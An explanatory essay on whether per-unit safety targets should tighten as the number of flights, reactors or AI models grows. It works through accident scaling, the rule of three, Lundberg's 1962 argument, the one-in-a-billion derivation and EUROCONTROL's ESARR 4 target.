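# Should safety limits per flight, per reactor or per AI model tighten as their number grows?

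## What happens to total accidents when activity grows and the rate per unit stays the same?

Regulators of dangerous technologies usually set limits per unit of activity, called *per-unit targets*. An aviation authority limits the number of accidents per flight hour, and a nuclear authority limits the frequency of severe fuel damage per reactor per year. The same target can conveniently apply to an operator with ten aircraft and one with a thousand, but it doesn't limit the total number of accidents. If each flight keeps the same chance of an accident and the number of flights doubles, the expected number of accidents doubles too. Whether per-unit targets should tighten as activity grows is an old question in air traffic management and nuclear power, and it now also arises for the most capable AI models.

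*Exposure* is the amount of activity over which accidents are counted, measured in flights, flight hours or reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. (Nuclear documents also use "exposure" to mean a dose of radiation.) *Total risk* is the expected (long-run average) number of accidents a year across all units. In the simplest case, it equals the accident rate per unit multiplied by the exposure.

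An imaginary air transport system with one accident per million flights and 20 million flights a year has 20 accidents a year on average. Suppose its traffic grows by 3.6% a year, the baseline scenario in *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004), a guidance document on air traffic management (ATM) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air navigation organisation. After 20 years there are 1.036^20 ≈ 2.03 times as many flights, or about 40.6 million a year, and at the old rate they produce about 41 accidents. To stay at 20 accidents, the rate must fall to 20 / 40.6, or about 0.49 per million flights, which requires a steady reduction of roughly 3.5% a year.

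The required rate depends a good deal on the growth forecast. In the same document's low scenario, with growth of 2.5% a year, the old rate would lead to about 33 accidents, and holding the total at 20 would require a rate of 0.61 per million. In the high scenario, with growth of 4.7% a year, the old rate would lead to about 50 accidents, and the required rate would be 0.40 per million.

The choice of unit also matters. Suppose the average flight becomes twice as long, the number of flights stays the same, and every accident still happens at take-off or landing. The accident rate per flight hour halves, but the rate per flight and the yearly number of accidents do not change. An operator could therefore meet a tighter hourly target by flying longer routes, without making anything safer.

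### Individual and societal risk

Growth affects a single passenger and a country differently. *Individual risk* is the risk to one exposed person, and *societal risk* is the risk of accidents to society as a whole. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for a general audience, uses this distinction throughout. Individual risk is calculated for a person who lives within a certain distance of a plant or follows a particular pattern of life. The calculation has to be based on the group that is exposed to the risk. HSE points out that a national average risk of dying while hang-gliding is meaningless, because only people who hang-glide run that risk.

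In the imaginary system, someone who takes ten flights a year has about a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being on a flight that has an accident, whether there are 20 million flights or 41 million. When the rate per flight stays constant, the total number of accidents roughly doubles, but the risk to anyone who flies as often as before stays the same. Reactors work in much the same way if new ones are built far from old ones. Someone who lives beside one reactor faces roughly twice the risk if a second, identical one is built next door.

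A limit on individual risk can also allow more accidents than one might expect. *Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety* (1995), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying from accidents at a single installation. A person who receives a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts in an accident has about a 5 in 1,000 chance of eventually dying from it. The individual limit alone would therefore permit such an accident about twice in 1,000 years at each plant, or nearly one chance in ten over a plant's 40-year life. The group thought the public would probably not tolerate this, and proposed holding the chance of accidents that call for simple local countermeasures to about 1 in 10,000 a year. A hundred widely spaced plants, each just within the individual limit, would together have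 a 100-millisievert accident about once every five years.

Societal risk is also more than a sum of individual risks, because it includes evacuation, lost land and lost production. The IAEA observes that society reacts more sharply to several visible deaths in one event than to a larger number spread over separate events. A count of accidents is therefore only a rough measure of societal risk, and it works best when the accidents are of similar size.

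### Three ways for accidents to grow

The examples so far assume that twice the activity means twice the accidents. A more general form is

A = k × N^a

where A is the expected number of accidents a year, N is the number of units, and k is a constant for how dangerous the activity is at a given scale. The exponent a describes how accidents respond to growth. If N grows by a factor g and k does not change, accidents grow by g^a. To keep A where it was, k has to fall to 1/g^a of its old value.

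An engine failure on one aircraft does not usually make an engine failure on another more likely. When **failures are independent (a = 1)**, each unit adds its own small chance of an accident, so total accidents rise in proportion to N, and k is the accident rate per unit. If activity doubles, k must halve to keep total accidents the same.

**Accidents that need two units to meet (a ≈ 2).** A mid-air collision takes two aircraft, so the expected number of collisions depends on the number of pairs. Among N aircraft there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 aircraft and 19,900 for 200, about four times as many. Researchers call this the "gas model", because molecules in an ideal gas collide in the same way. *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the number of pairs by the average probability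 that a pair is in conflict, meaning that their predicted paths bring them closer than the required separation. If traffic doubles in the same airspace, k has to fall to about a quarter to keep the expected total the same.

The square law assumes that the extra aircraft fly in the same volume of air at the same time. If the airspace grows along with the traffic, any given pair is less likely to meet, and the exponent a moves back towards 1. Pilots and controllers also usually have time to resolve a conflict before it becomes a collision. Endoh (1982), in *Aircraft collision models*, cites American figures of 33 mid-air collisions a year on average for 1974 to 1978 and 227 reported near-collisions in 1975; conflicts were far more numerous still. Collisions follow the square of traffic only if the share of conflicts that nobody resolves stays the same. That share could rise if controllers are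 overloaded, or fall with new equipment.

The value of k also depends on how the airspace is designed. One design that Sunil and colleagues studied assigns each range of headings its own altitude, so aircraft cruising at the same level fly in similar directions and approach one another more slowly. This lowers the chance of conflict per pair. The gain is limited because climbing and descending aircraft still cross the layers. In the study's simulations of layers with a narrow range of headings, these aircraft caused most of the conflicts.

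**One shared flaw (a ≈ 0).** A *common-cause failure* is one cause that makes several units fail together. HSE gives an example from a single reactor, where an electrical fault stops both emergency feedwater pumps, so the second pump gives no protection against that fault. The usual remedy is diversity, such as powering one pump with electricity and the other with a steam turbine. Diversity helps less with complicated designs. In software experiments, designers who worked independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

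If two systems occasionally fail from the same cause, they can fail together far more often than a calculation that assumes independence predicts. In an example from HSE, the main feedwater system fails once in 100 years and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands, so both fail together about once in 10 million years if their failures are independent. Suppose that one in every thousand feedwater failures has a cause that also disables the shutdown system. Both would then fail together about once in 100,000 years, a hundred times as often. The IAEA therefore warns analysts to accept independence only after a critical study of the system.

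Suppose every unit in a fleet contains the same faulty part, and an outside event makes them all fail at once, on average once in 100 years. Going from 10 units to 20 does not change how often this happens, but it doubles the harm because 20 units fail instead of 10. The failure rate per unit, k, can therefore stay the same to keep the number of events constant, but must halve to keep the expected harm constant, just as with independent failures. Expected harm grows faster if any single unit can trigger the shared flaw in all the others. The frequency and size of events then both grow with the number of units, N, so expected harm grows with N².

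What k has to do differs from what an observer sees in the accident statistics. The observed rate per unit is A/N, which equals k × N^(a − 1). For a doubling of N, with a shared-flaw event counted as one accident, the numbers are these:

| | Total accidents if k stays the same | Observed rate per unit if k stays the same | k needed to hold the total | Observed rate per unit when the total holds |
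|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | doubles | unchanged | one half | one half |
| Accidents between two units | quadruples | doubles | one quarter | one half |
| One shared flaw | unchanged | halves | unchanged | one half |

The last column is the same in every row because the same number of accidents spread over twice as many units gives half the rate. But the safety work needed to halve the rate differs greatly. With collisions, an air traffic service has to halve k just to keep the rate per flight constant when traffic doubles. With a shared flaw, the recorded rate of events per unit halves without any safety work when the number of units doubles.

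Real activities mix the three. If one of the 20 accidents in the imaginary system is a mid-air collision and the other 19 are independent, growth by a factor of 2.03 raises the independent accidents to about 38.5 and the collisions to about 4.1. The total is 42.7, slightly more than the 40.6 there would be if all the accidents were independent, but collisions rise from 5% of accidents to nearly 10%.

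### Rare events and clean records

An expected 0.01 accidents a year is harder to picture than an expected 20, but it means roughly a 1% chance of at least one accident in a year. For independent events with a steady average frequency, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of at least one event as 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number in the period and e is about 2.718. The chance and the expected number are nearly equal when λ is below about 0.1. As λ rises further, the expected number grows faster than the chance, which cannot exceed 1.

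If each of 100 units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, the expected number of accidents is 0.01 a year, or 0.4 over 40 years, and the chance of at least one in that time is about 33%. With 1,000 units at the same rate, the expected number over 40 years is 4 and the chance of at least one is about 98%. Increasing the number of units tenfold therefore increases the expected number of accidents tenfold, but only about triples the chance of having at least one.

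Even the expected number of deaths can mislead when accidents are rare and very large. The IAEA gives the example of an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is one death a year, but in any given year either no one dies or about 1,000 people do. The IAEA advises stating the probability and the consequence separately whenever the expected number of events is below one.

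Targets are also hard to check when accidents are rare. If n independent units have run without an accident, the *rule of three* puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate at about 3/n. At that rate, n units would run without an accident only about 5% of the time, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. By the same rule, it takes 3 million accident-free flights to support a claim of at most one accident per million, and about 6.1 million to support a claim of at most 0.49 per million.

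A tighter target requires more evidence, but a larger fleet also supplies evidence faster. If the target tightens in proportion to the fleet's growth, the two effects cancel. With 100 reactors and a target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the rule requires 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, which take 300 calendar years. With 1,000 reactors and a target of 1 in 100,000, it requires 300,000 reactor-years, which also take 300 calendar years. If the target had stayed at 1 in 10,000, the larger fleet could have provided enough evidence in 30 years. For accidents this rare, regulators have to rely on calculation.

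The rule of three gives a cautious limit rather than a best guess, and combining several such limits into one figure compounds the caution, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. The rule also assumes that failures are independent. A year without trouble at a thousand identical reactors provides little evidence about whether they all share a flaw that no event has yet exposed.

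### Three policies

A regulator facing growth can choose among three broad policies, and the imaginary air transport system shows what each demands over its 20 years.

Under a *constant rate*, the target stays at one accident per million flights, so the yearly total rises from 20 accidents to about 41 as the number of flights grows. A passenger who takes ten flights a year faces the same risk as before.

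Under the *constant-total rule*, the expected yearly number of accidents must not rise, however much activity grows. European air traffic management followed this rule when it divided a historical yearly number of accidents by the flight hours it forecast for a later year. In the example, the rate falls to 0.49 per million, and the same passenger's individual risk roughly halves.

A *falling total* requires a larger improvement in the rate. Cutting accidents from 20 to 10 despite the growth means lowering the rate to about 0.25 per million, an improvement of nearly 7% a year for two decades.

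Many policies fall between the first two. If the accident rate falls by 2% a year while traffic grows by 3.6%, each passenger becomes safer, but the annual total still rises to about 27. The constant-total rule also permits a higher accident rate when traffic shrinks. If traffic fell by half, 20 accidents a year would amount to two per million flights, twice the old rate. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add a second condition, that the per-unit target may tighten but never loosen.

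## Where did aviation's safety targets come from, and did they depend on the amount of flying?

By the early 1960s the accident rate of the world's scheduled airlines had stopped falling, while their traffic was growing by about 12% a year. In a 1962 lecture, *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*, Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's Aeronautical Research Institute, argued that the rate would have to fall as traffic grew, because the public reacts to the number of crashes.

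By his figures, airlines had about 11 passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles, about the same as in 1953. That meant roughly three fatal accidents per million flight hours, or one crash for every 33 aircraft over a service life of 10,000 hours. He agreed that individual passengers had little to fear, since they could fly around the world an average of about 3,700 times before dying in a crash. But newspaper readers learn about crashes rather than rates, and if the rate stayed constant as flying grew, they would read about more crashes every year.

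Lundberg expected traffic among the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, to grow about 14-fold by 2000. If the rate stayed the same, he estimated, scheduled flights worldwide would kill around 30,000 people a year early in the 21st century. Including charter flights, which had a worse record, he estimated about 60,000 deaths a year around 2010, with three or four major crashes every day. He thought this would scare people away from flying and stop traffic from growing.

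Lundberg's evidence about the public was fairly thin. He had two anxious passages from aviation magazines, research in which people often named fear as the main drawback of flying, and reports that airlines were planning campaigns against that fear. None of it shows whether people were reacting to the number of crashes or to how dramatic each one was. Traffic was also growing quickly despite the crashes. Lundberg believed it would have grown even faster with fewer accidents, which may be true, but he couldn't test this.

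### Goals that tighten more slowly than traffic grows

Lundberg first worked out what it would take to hold deaths on scheduled flights at 400 a year worldwide, about half the current number in ICAO states. He called this curve desirable in theory but unattainable in practice. He then proposed a looser set of goals, each fixed for a particular year:

| Year | Expected traffic (billion passenger-miles) | Deaths per billion passenger-miles that would hold the total at 400 | Proposed goal (deaths per billion passenger-miles) | Deaths a year under the goal |
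|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 450 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 450 |
| 1995 | 1,200 | 0.33 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 480 to 720 |
| 2010 | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 625 to 1,000 |

Traffic was expected to grow 5.6-fold between 1980 and 2010, while the permitted rate was to fall by a factor of 2.5 to 4. Yearly deaths would therefore rise by between 40% and 120%. So even the man who argued for tightening limits as traffic grew did not ask for yearly deaths to stay constant after 1980. He did not say whether the rise was acceptable or merely unavoidable.

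He preferred steps to a continuously moving goal because safety improves slowly. The accident rate of 1962 reflected rules and aircraft designs from 10 to 15 years earlier. He wanted authorities to set each later goal 20 to 25 years ahead, once they had seen how both the accident rate and public confidence had responded to the previous one. (The rate did eventually fall much faster than traffic grew: Cirium, an aviation data company, reports about 80% fewer passenger deaths than in the 1990s, with three times as many passengers.)

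Lundberg was concerned with the growth of aviation as a whole, and he rejected the idea that the limit for an aircraft type should depend on how many of that type are flying. Some people in the industry thought a rare type could be less safe, because a small fleet would have few accidents anyway. He pointed out that the overall accident rate would then rise with the number of different types. Fifty small fleets, each with a relaxed limit, would have more accidents than one large fleet with a strict limit that flew the same total hours.

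He also opposed stricter limits for large fleets. Nobody knows at the design stage how many aircraft a manufacturer will sell, and a limit that tightened with sales would penalize a successful design. His rule was that manufacturers should think of each type as if it were the only one in the world, and small airlines should think of themselves the same way.

He did make an exception for aircraft size. A crash that kills several hundred people damages public confidence more than a small one, so he suggested that aircraft with more than about 75 seats be at least five times as safe per hour as smaller ones.

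### The collision target follows a falling trend

Air traffic planners have their own limit, the *target level of safety*, which is the highest accident rate they will tolerate when they design airspace and procedures, usually stated per flight hour. They use it to decide, for example, how far apart aircraft have to fly. Better navigation equipment lets aircraft fly closer together, but the planners first have to show that the remaining collision risk is low enough. Such calculations allowed them to cut the vertical separation above 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000.

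Brooker (2007), in *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, explains how planners derive the target. They begin with the past rate of fatal aircraft accidents per 10 million flying hours. They count aircraft rather than deaths because controllers handle aircraft, so a collision with deaths on both aircraft counts as two accidents. They then fit a falling curve to the historical rates and extend it to a future "design year". Finally, they divide the resulting rate among kinds of accident, including mid-air collisions.

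Suppose the rate is 10 accidents per 10 million hours and has been falling by 5% a year. If planners extend that trend to a design year 15 years ahead, they get a target of about 4.6 for all accidents together. Extending it another five years gives about 3.6. The target tightens because they expect aviation to keep improving at the same pace.

An ICAO panel arrived in 1995 at 1.5 fatal aircraft accidents per 100 million flight hours from collisions en route in controlled airspace. The figure covers every cause, whether mechanical, procedural or human. The panel split it equally over the three dimensions in which aircraft keep their distance, so that collisions from lost vertical separation, for instance, get 5 per billion flight hours. (Europe's later target of 1.55 per 100 million is almost the same number, but it comes from a different calculation, in which traffic growth does appear.)

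Under a trend-line target, the number of accidents per year can fall or rise, depending on how fast the accident rate falls compared with traffic growth. If the rate in the example keeps falling by 5% a year and traffic grows by 3.6%, total accidents fall by about 1.6% a year. If traffic instead doubles every decade, as air travel typically did over the 60 years that Brooker reviews, they rise by about 1.8% a year. The method would give the same target in both cases. Brooker also notes that the curve has tended to flatten in recent years. A flatter curve leads to a looser target, even if traffic is about to grow quickly.

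More flying makes the target harder to meet, because the number of collisions rises roughly with the square of traffic in the same airspace. Lundberg had already warned that collision rates would rise with traffic unless air traffic control and collision-avoidance equipment improved.

Accident records help little in checking whether airspace meets the target, because mid-air collisions are rare. Brooker counts only two among 89 fatal accidents to commercial jets over a decade. Planners therefore use collision risk models. A simple one multiplies how often an aircraft strays across another's flight path by the chance that the two then pass very close to each other. This works reasonably well for navigation errors, because planners can measure the error rate, but badly for misunderstandings between pilots and controllers, because these can develop and be resolved in too many different ways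 to model.

Two important defences against collisions did not come from these targets. After a controller's mistake in Britain sent two aircraft towards each other north of Heathrow, the head of the Civil Aviation Authority asked what was preventing a collision. In Brooker's reconstruction of the conversation, the reply was "ATC Supervisor plus chance". The authority's chairman then pushed for a computer system that warns controllers when aircraft are about to come too close, and it entered service in 1988.

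An airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and the wreckage killed 15 people on the ground. The next year Congress required a collision-avoidance system on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. This fits Lundberg's view that the public cares more about crashes than about crash rates. But a single collision was enough to prompt the law, without any forecast that the total number of crashes would rise.

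### One in a billion

The best-known number in aviation safety concerns the aircraft itself. A failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. JAA's *System Design and Analysis* sets out where this comes from. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) coordinated European airworthiness rules at the time, and their guidance largely follows an American text from 1988. The reasoning has three steps:

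1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. About 10% of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per 10 million flight hours. The JAA thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse.
3. Nobody can tell whether a design meets this limit until they have analysed all its systems together. The JAA therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions of this severity, and gave each an equal share.

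In numbers,

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Fleet size and traffic growth do not appear in this derivation. The first number is an old accident rate, the second is a share of accidents, and the third is a rough guess about how complicated an aircraft is. The guess matters because a design with 200 such failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have serious accidents from system failures twice as often as the JAA intended.

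The calculation is also limited to the tenth of accidents that came from system failures, and it excludes software errors. The JAA saw no feasible way to estimate how many errors remain in a program after testing, so it relied on separate standards for software development.

Under the same limit, a larger fleet has more accidents. Suppose 500 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, and all 100 failure conditions are exactly at the limit. The fleet flies 1.5 million hours a year and has a serious accident from a system failure about once every seven years. A fleet of 5,000 has three such accidents every two years, although each aircraft is as safe as before.

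Lundberg also arrived at one in a billion, but he did consider the amount of flying. He wanted to divide the total permitted accident rate among different causes, and he gave structural fatigue a share of one fatal failure per billion flight hours. He thought passengers would find it completely inexcusable for a wing to break in good weather. He calculated that, at that rate, scheduled airlines worldwide would have such an accident about once every 30 to 40 years. That might satisfy the public, but he wondered whether the share should be ten times smaller. If airlines flew three times as many hours, the same share would mean an accident every 10 to 13 years.

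According to the aviation magazine Vertical, Concorde's complex systems increased the need for explicit safety objectives, and the practice of setting probability limits for aircraft systems later spread from supersonic aircraft to the rules for other large aeroplanes. One agreed principle was that a new aircraft must not increase risk. Lundberg had spent much of his 1962 lecture arguing against supersonic airliners, partly because he expected their many new features to bring unforeseeable dangers.

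Service records cannot confirm a limit this low. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one in a billion per flight hour takes about 3 billion flight hours without the failure, which even the fleet of 5,000 aircraft would need 200 years to fly. The JAA warn that a record without a particular failure "can never be enough" to show that the failure is extremely improbable. Manufacturers instead have to show by analysis and engineering judgement that a design meets the limit, and the guidance generally does not let them treat any single-component failure as rare enough to ignore.

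The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced its 1988 guidance with *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers still calculate an average probability of failure per flight hour. Following a 2020 Act of Congress, the new version puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond.

### Small aircraft in large numbers

Air taxis make the question of fleet size more pressing, because their developers hope to fly many of these small, usually electric aircraft, which take off vertically, over cities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which took over from the JAA, has separate rules for them. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit for catastrophic failures in the stricter category, "Enhanced", is again one in a billion flight hours. Minor failures may happen once in a thousand hours.

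An air taxi carrying a handful of people thus has the same limit per failure as an airliner carrying hundreds. Lundberg expected a boom in short flights by aircraft that need little or no runway, and proposed instead allowing small aircraft one fatal accident per million hours and large ones one per 5 or 10 million. He thought the public would tolerate this because each accident would kill fewer people and safer large aircraft would keep the total number of accidents from rising.

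His other reason was that short flights involve more take-offs and landings per hour, which makes an hourly safety limit harder to meet. An air taxi that makes four 15-minute flights in an hour has four take-offs and four landings, while a long-haul airliner may have none. If a failure is dangerous only at take-off, it has to be much less likely on each air taxi flight than on each long-haul flight to meet the same hourly limit.

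The total number of accidents again depends on the size of the fleet. If a design had 100 failure conditions exactly at the limit, a fleet of 10,000 air taxis that each flew 1,000 hours a year would have one accident a year, and a fleet of 100,000 would have ten.

### The return of the growth argument

Lundberg's argument reappeared in North America in the 1990s, under much the same conditions as in 1962. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reports that the fatal accident rate of US airlines levelled off early in the decade after a long decline. Forecasters expected the amount of flying to double in 15 to 20 years, and the industry worried that twice as many accidents would alarm the public. To keep the number of accidents constant, airlines would have had to cut the rate by 3.4% to 4.5% a year.

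The FAA forecast that flying would grow by 37% from 1999 to 2007. According to *Improving Air Safety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Clinton administration feared that the public would not accept the extra accidents, and in 1998 it launched Safer Skies, a programme to reduce the accident rate. Keeping the number of accidents constant over the forecast period would have required cutting the rate by about 27%. This was demanding because the industry had already dealt with the most obvious causes of crashes, and the remaining causes were often more complicated.

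The reasoning in Transport Canada's *Background* to safety management systems is almost identical. The rate of aircraft losses per 100,000 departures had levelled off at its lowest level ever while departures were increasing. The department wrote that "it is assumed" the public would find any appreciable increase in accidents unacceptable, and concluded that the rate had to fall further. In both periods, people made this argument after the accident rate had stopped falling. As long as the rate falls at least as fast as traffic grows, the yearly number of accidents doesn't rise, and a regulator has little reason to mention growth.

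## How did Europe write traffic growth into its air traffic target?

Transport ministers from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which has more member states than the EU, asked EUROCONTROL in 1997 for a single strategy covering flights from gate to gate, and EUROCONTROL published a proposed version in May 1998 (Flight Safety Foundation, 1998). The resulting *ATM Strategy for 2000+* included the objective that the number of accidents caused by air traffic management must not increase. This objective applies the constant-total rule to one cause of accidents.

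An engineer designing a new radar display needs a limit per flight or per flight hour, and can do little with a yearly total for a whole continent. EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission had to find such a limit. SKYbrary's *European Safety Regulatory Requirements (ESARRs)*, an article in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, describes the commission's origins. In 1997 the member states agreed to develop common safety rules through a body separate from the organisations that provide air traffic services.

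The commission published its limit in April 2001 in EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM*, better known as ESARR 4. For commercial aircraft, air traffic management may directly contribute to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, or 2.31 per 100 million flights. Service providers have to take this limit into account whenever they assess a change to their systems.

### Dividing old accidents by future traffic

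The commission set out its calculation in a separate paper, SRC Policy Document 1. EUROCONTROL repeated the steps in its 2004 guidance for states:

1. Count the accidents per year in a past period. The commission used 1988 to 1999.
2. Multiply by the share of accidents to which air traffic management directly contributed. The commission used 2%.
3. Divide by the number of flight hours forecast for 2015.

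In short,

limit = (past accidents per year × 0.02) ÷ flight hours in 2015.

The target accounts for traffic growth by combining an accident figure from the 1990s with the flight hours forecast for 2015, so a higher traffic forecast gives a stricter limit.

Dividing the limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour by the 2% share gives 7.75 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.78 accidents per million flight hours. This is the old yearly total of accidents from all causes divided by the flight hours forecast for 2015, but we can't work out either number separately from the ratio. If the forecast had been 20 million flight hours, for example, the old total would have been 15.5 accidents a year. Air traffic management would have contributed to 0.31 of them, or roughly one every three years. If traffic in the 1990s had been half the forecast, the old rate of accidents involving air traffic management would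 have been 3.1 per 100 million flight hours, twice the new limit.

Many of these accidents would have killed nobody. ESARR 4 uses the international definition of an accident, which includes serious injuries and structural damage that needs major repair. (ICAO's collision target counts only fatal accidents.)

The 2% is the least certain part of the calculation, and the limit is proportional to it, so a share of 4% would have given a limit of 3.1 per 100 million hours. Experts count a "direct" contribution when something in air traffic management was part of the chain of events and the accident would not have happened without it, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. In EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005), the commission says it used professional judgement to set the highest acceptable share and then checked it against 20 years of accidents. That is longer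 than the 12 years in the 2004 guidance, perhaps because the commission used separate data for the check. It did not want to rely on accident records alone, because poor reporting can make air traffic management look safer than it is and lead to an unrealistically strict limit.

An engineer at NATS, Britain's air traffic service, remembers the calculation slightly differently. In a mailing-list post, *A different Historical Question*, Spriggs (2017) recalls that someone worked out an accident rate per flight and someone else applied an "improvement factor" to get 2.31 per 100 million flights. Dividing by 1.5 hours, the usual assumption for an average flight, gave an hourly limit of 1.54 per 100 million flight hours, which Spriggs says was rounded up to 1.55. The improvement factor may have been the allowance for traffic growth, but the account is one person's memory of work done almost two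 decades earlier.

### A fixed limit for a moving total

An hourly limit calculated from a yearly total matches that total exactly in only one year. Suppose the limit is based on 2015 traffic, and traffic grows steadily by 3.6% a year. In 2001 traffic is 39% below its 2015 level, so a system operating exactly at the limit has 39% fewer accidents than the old yearly total. In 2015 it has the same number, and by 2025 it has 42% more if nobody has changed the limit. If traffic in 2015 turns out 10% higher than forecast, the limit allows 10% more accidents than the ministers wanted.

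The commission planned to check its assumptions from time to time, but EUROCONTROL also wanted to avoid giving designers a "moving target". Lundberg had also preferred fixed steps. With a fixed limit, the total stays constant only if someone recalculates the limit as traffic grows.

ESARR 4 does guard against the opposite problem, in which traffic falls short of the forecast and service providers could become less safe without exceeding the limit. It requires them to improve safety further "whenever reasonable", even after showing that they meet the limit.

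Another difficulty is that the limit applies to air traffic management as a whole, so a new radar display may use only a small part of it. EUROCONTROL warned that someone could "unscrupulously" divide the system into many parts and let each one use the full limit. With 20 parts, the total risk could be 20 times as high as intended. Service providers therefore have to divide the limit among hazards, but the commission did not tell them how, because nobody had a reliable model of how individual hazards lead to accidents. To divide its own limit, the JAA had assumed 100 failure conditions per aircraft.

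ESARR 4 also sorts the effects of hazards into five severity classes, from accidents to no effect on safety, but it sets a numerical limit only for accidents. The commission left individual states to set the limits for incidents because Europe had no reliable incident statistics.

### National limits

In 2004, EUROCONTROL offered states an optional method for calculating a national limit. The first three steps are the same as in the European calculation, but use national accident data and a national traffic forecast. In the fourth step, the state compares its result with the European limit, and in the fifth it decides which limit to use.

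For example, if a state had 24 accidents in the 12 years from 1988 to 1999, it averaged two a year. At the 2% share, air traffic management contributed to 0.04 of these a year. If the state expects 2 million flight hours in 2015, its own figure is 2.0 per 100 million hours. This is looser than the European 1.55, so the state has to use 1.55.

If the same state expects 4 million flight hours, its own figure is 1.0 per 100 million. It can choose between 1.0 and 1.55, or pick something stricter. If it takes the European limit of 1.55, it permits 0.062 accidents a year, 55% more than in the past. Some countries understood the objective in the *ATM Strategy for 2000+* to mean that accidents must not increase within their own borders, so they could not accept a European limit looser than their own figure.

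The European total would not rise under either reading. The European limit is the old total divided by Europe's expected traffic, so if every state operated exactly at that limit, the total would stay the same, though some countries would have more accidents than before and others fewer. If the countries whose own figures are lower kept to those figures, the European total would fall. The disagreement was about whose total should stay constant, a question that also arises for an airline or a single airport.

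The method breaks down for a state with no recorded accidents, because dividing zero by any amount of traffic gives a rate of zero, which no air traffic system can guarantee. Such records are not unusual. A state with 2 million flight hours a year, operating exactly at the European limit, would have an accident involving air traffic management about once in 32 years. Even with constant traffic, it would have about a 69% chance of having none in 12 years.

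EUROCONTROL suggested that a state with no accidents on record first search ICAO's database. If it found nothing there, it could use the European figure. A state whose accidents did not involve air traffic management could assume the European share of 2% or ask experts to choose another. A state without its own traffic forecast could use one from EUROCONTROL, preferably the high scenario. EUROCONTROL also recommended regular reviews, because the first calculation was likely to be very uncertain.

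### One reduction for every kind of accident

People working on navigation projects, such as new procedures for approaching a runway, had trouble applying the European limit. Their changes affect pilots and aircraft as well as controllers, and "ATM" and its "direct" contribution were hard to define. A later EUROCONTROL draft, *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, proposed separate targets for each kind of accident and each phase of flight, whatever the cause. It kept the objective of a constant total and made the allowance for traffic growth more explicit.

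The draft first estimates the risk in 2004. Between 1990 and 2002, large Western-built jets made 207.4 million flights worldwide and had 34 fatal accidents in which the aircraft hit the ground while still under control, or about 16 per 100 million flights. The best-fitting trend was a fall of 8% a year, which lowers the estimate for 2004 to 51% of that average. Europe's rate was about 0.72 times the world's, so the estimate for Europe in 2004 is about 6 per 100 million flights.

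EUROCONTROL then projected this rate to 2015. Its forecasts for growth in European traffic ranged from 2.4% to 5.3% a year, with 3.7% as the most likely value. The draft uses 5.3% and reduces the target by the same percentage each year for 11 years:

0.947¹¹ ≈ 0.55.

The target for this kind of accident is therefore about 3.3 per 100 million flights, which the draft rounds to 3.

Cutting the accident rate by 5.3% a year slightly more than offsets traffic growth of 5.3% a year. After 11 years, traffic is 1.053¹¹ ≈ 1.76 times as large, so holding yearly accidents constant requires multiplying the rate by 1/1.76 ≈ 0.57. The annual cuts multiply it by 0.55, which leaves yearly accidents about 3% below their 2004 level.

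The choice of forecast matters much more. EUROCONTROL used the high one so that the number of accidents would not rise even if traffic grew quickly. If growth was slower, the difference would be a safety margin:

| Traffic growth per year | Factor that would keep accidents constant | Accidents in 2015 if the rate falls to 0.55 of its 2004 level (2004 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 0.77 | 71 |
| 3.7% | 0.67 | 82 |
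| 5.3% | 0.57 | 97 |

Under the most likely traffic forecast, the original rule that accidents must not increase thus became a requirement that they fall by 18%. EUROCONTROL was prepared to reconsider the high forecast if the targets proved too demanding.

Some of this improvement was already under way. The overall fatal accident rate of large Western-built jets had fallen by about 4.5% a year from 1990 to 2002. Another 11 years at that pace would bring it to 0.60 of its 2004 level, close to the target of 0.55, and with traffic growing 3.7% a year there would be about 10% fewer accidents. Allowing for growth therefore required only slightly faster improvement than the existing trend for accidents as a whole. But EUROCONTROL had found no downward trend in landing accidents or collisions on the runway, so achieving the same reduction in those would require an improvement that had not yet begun.

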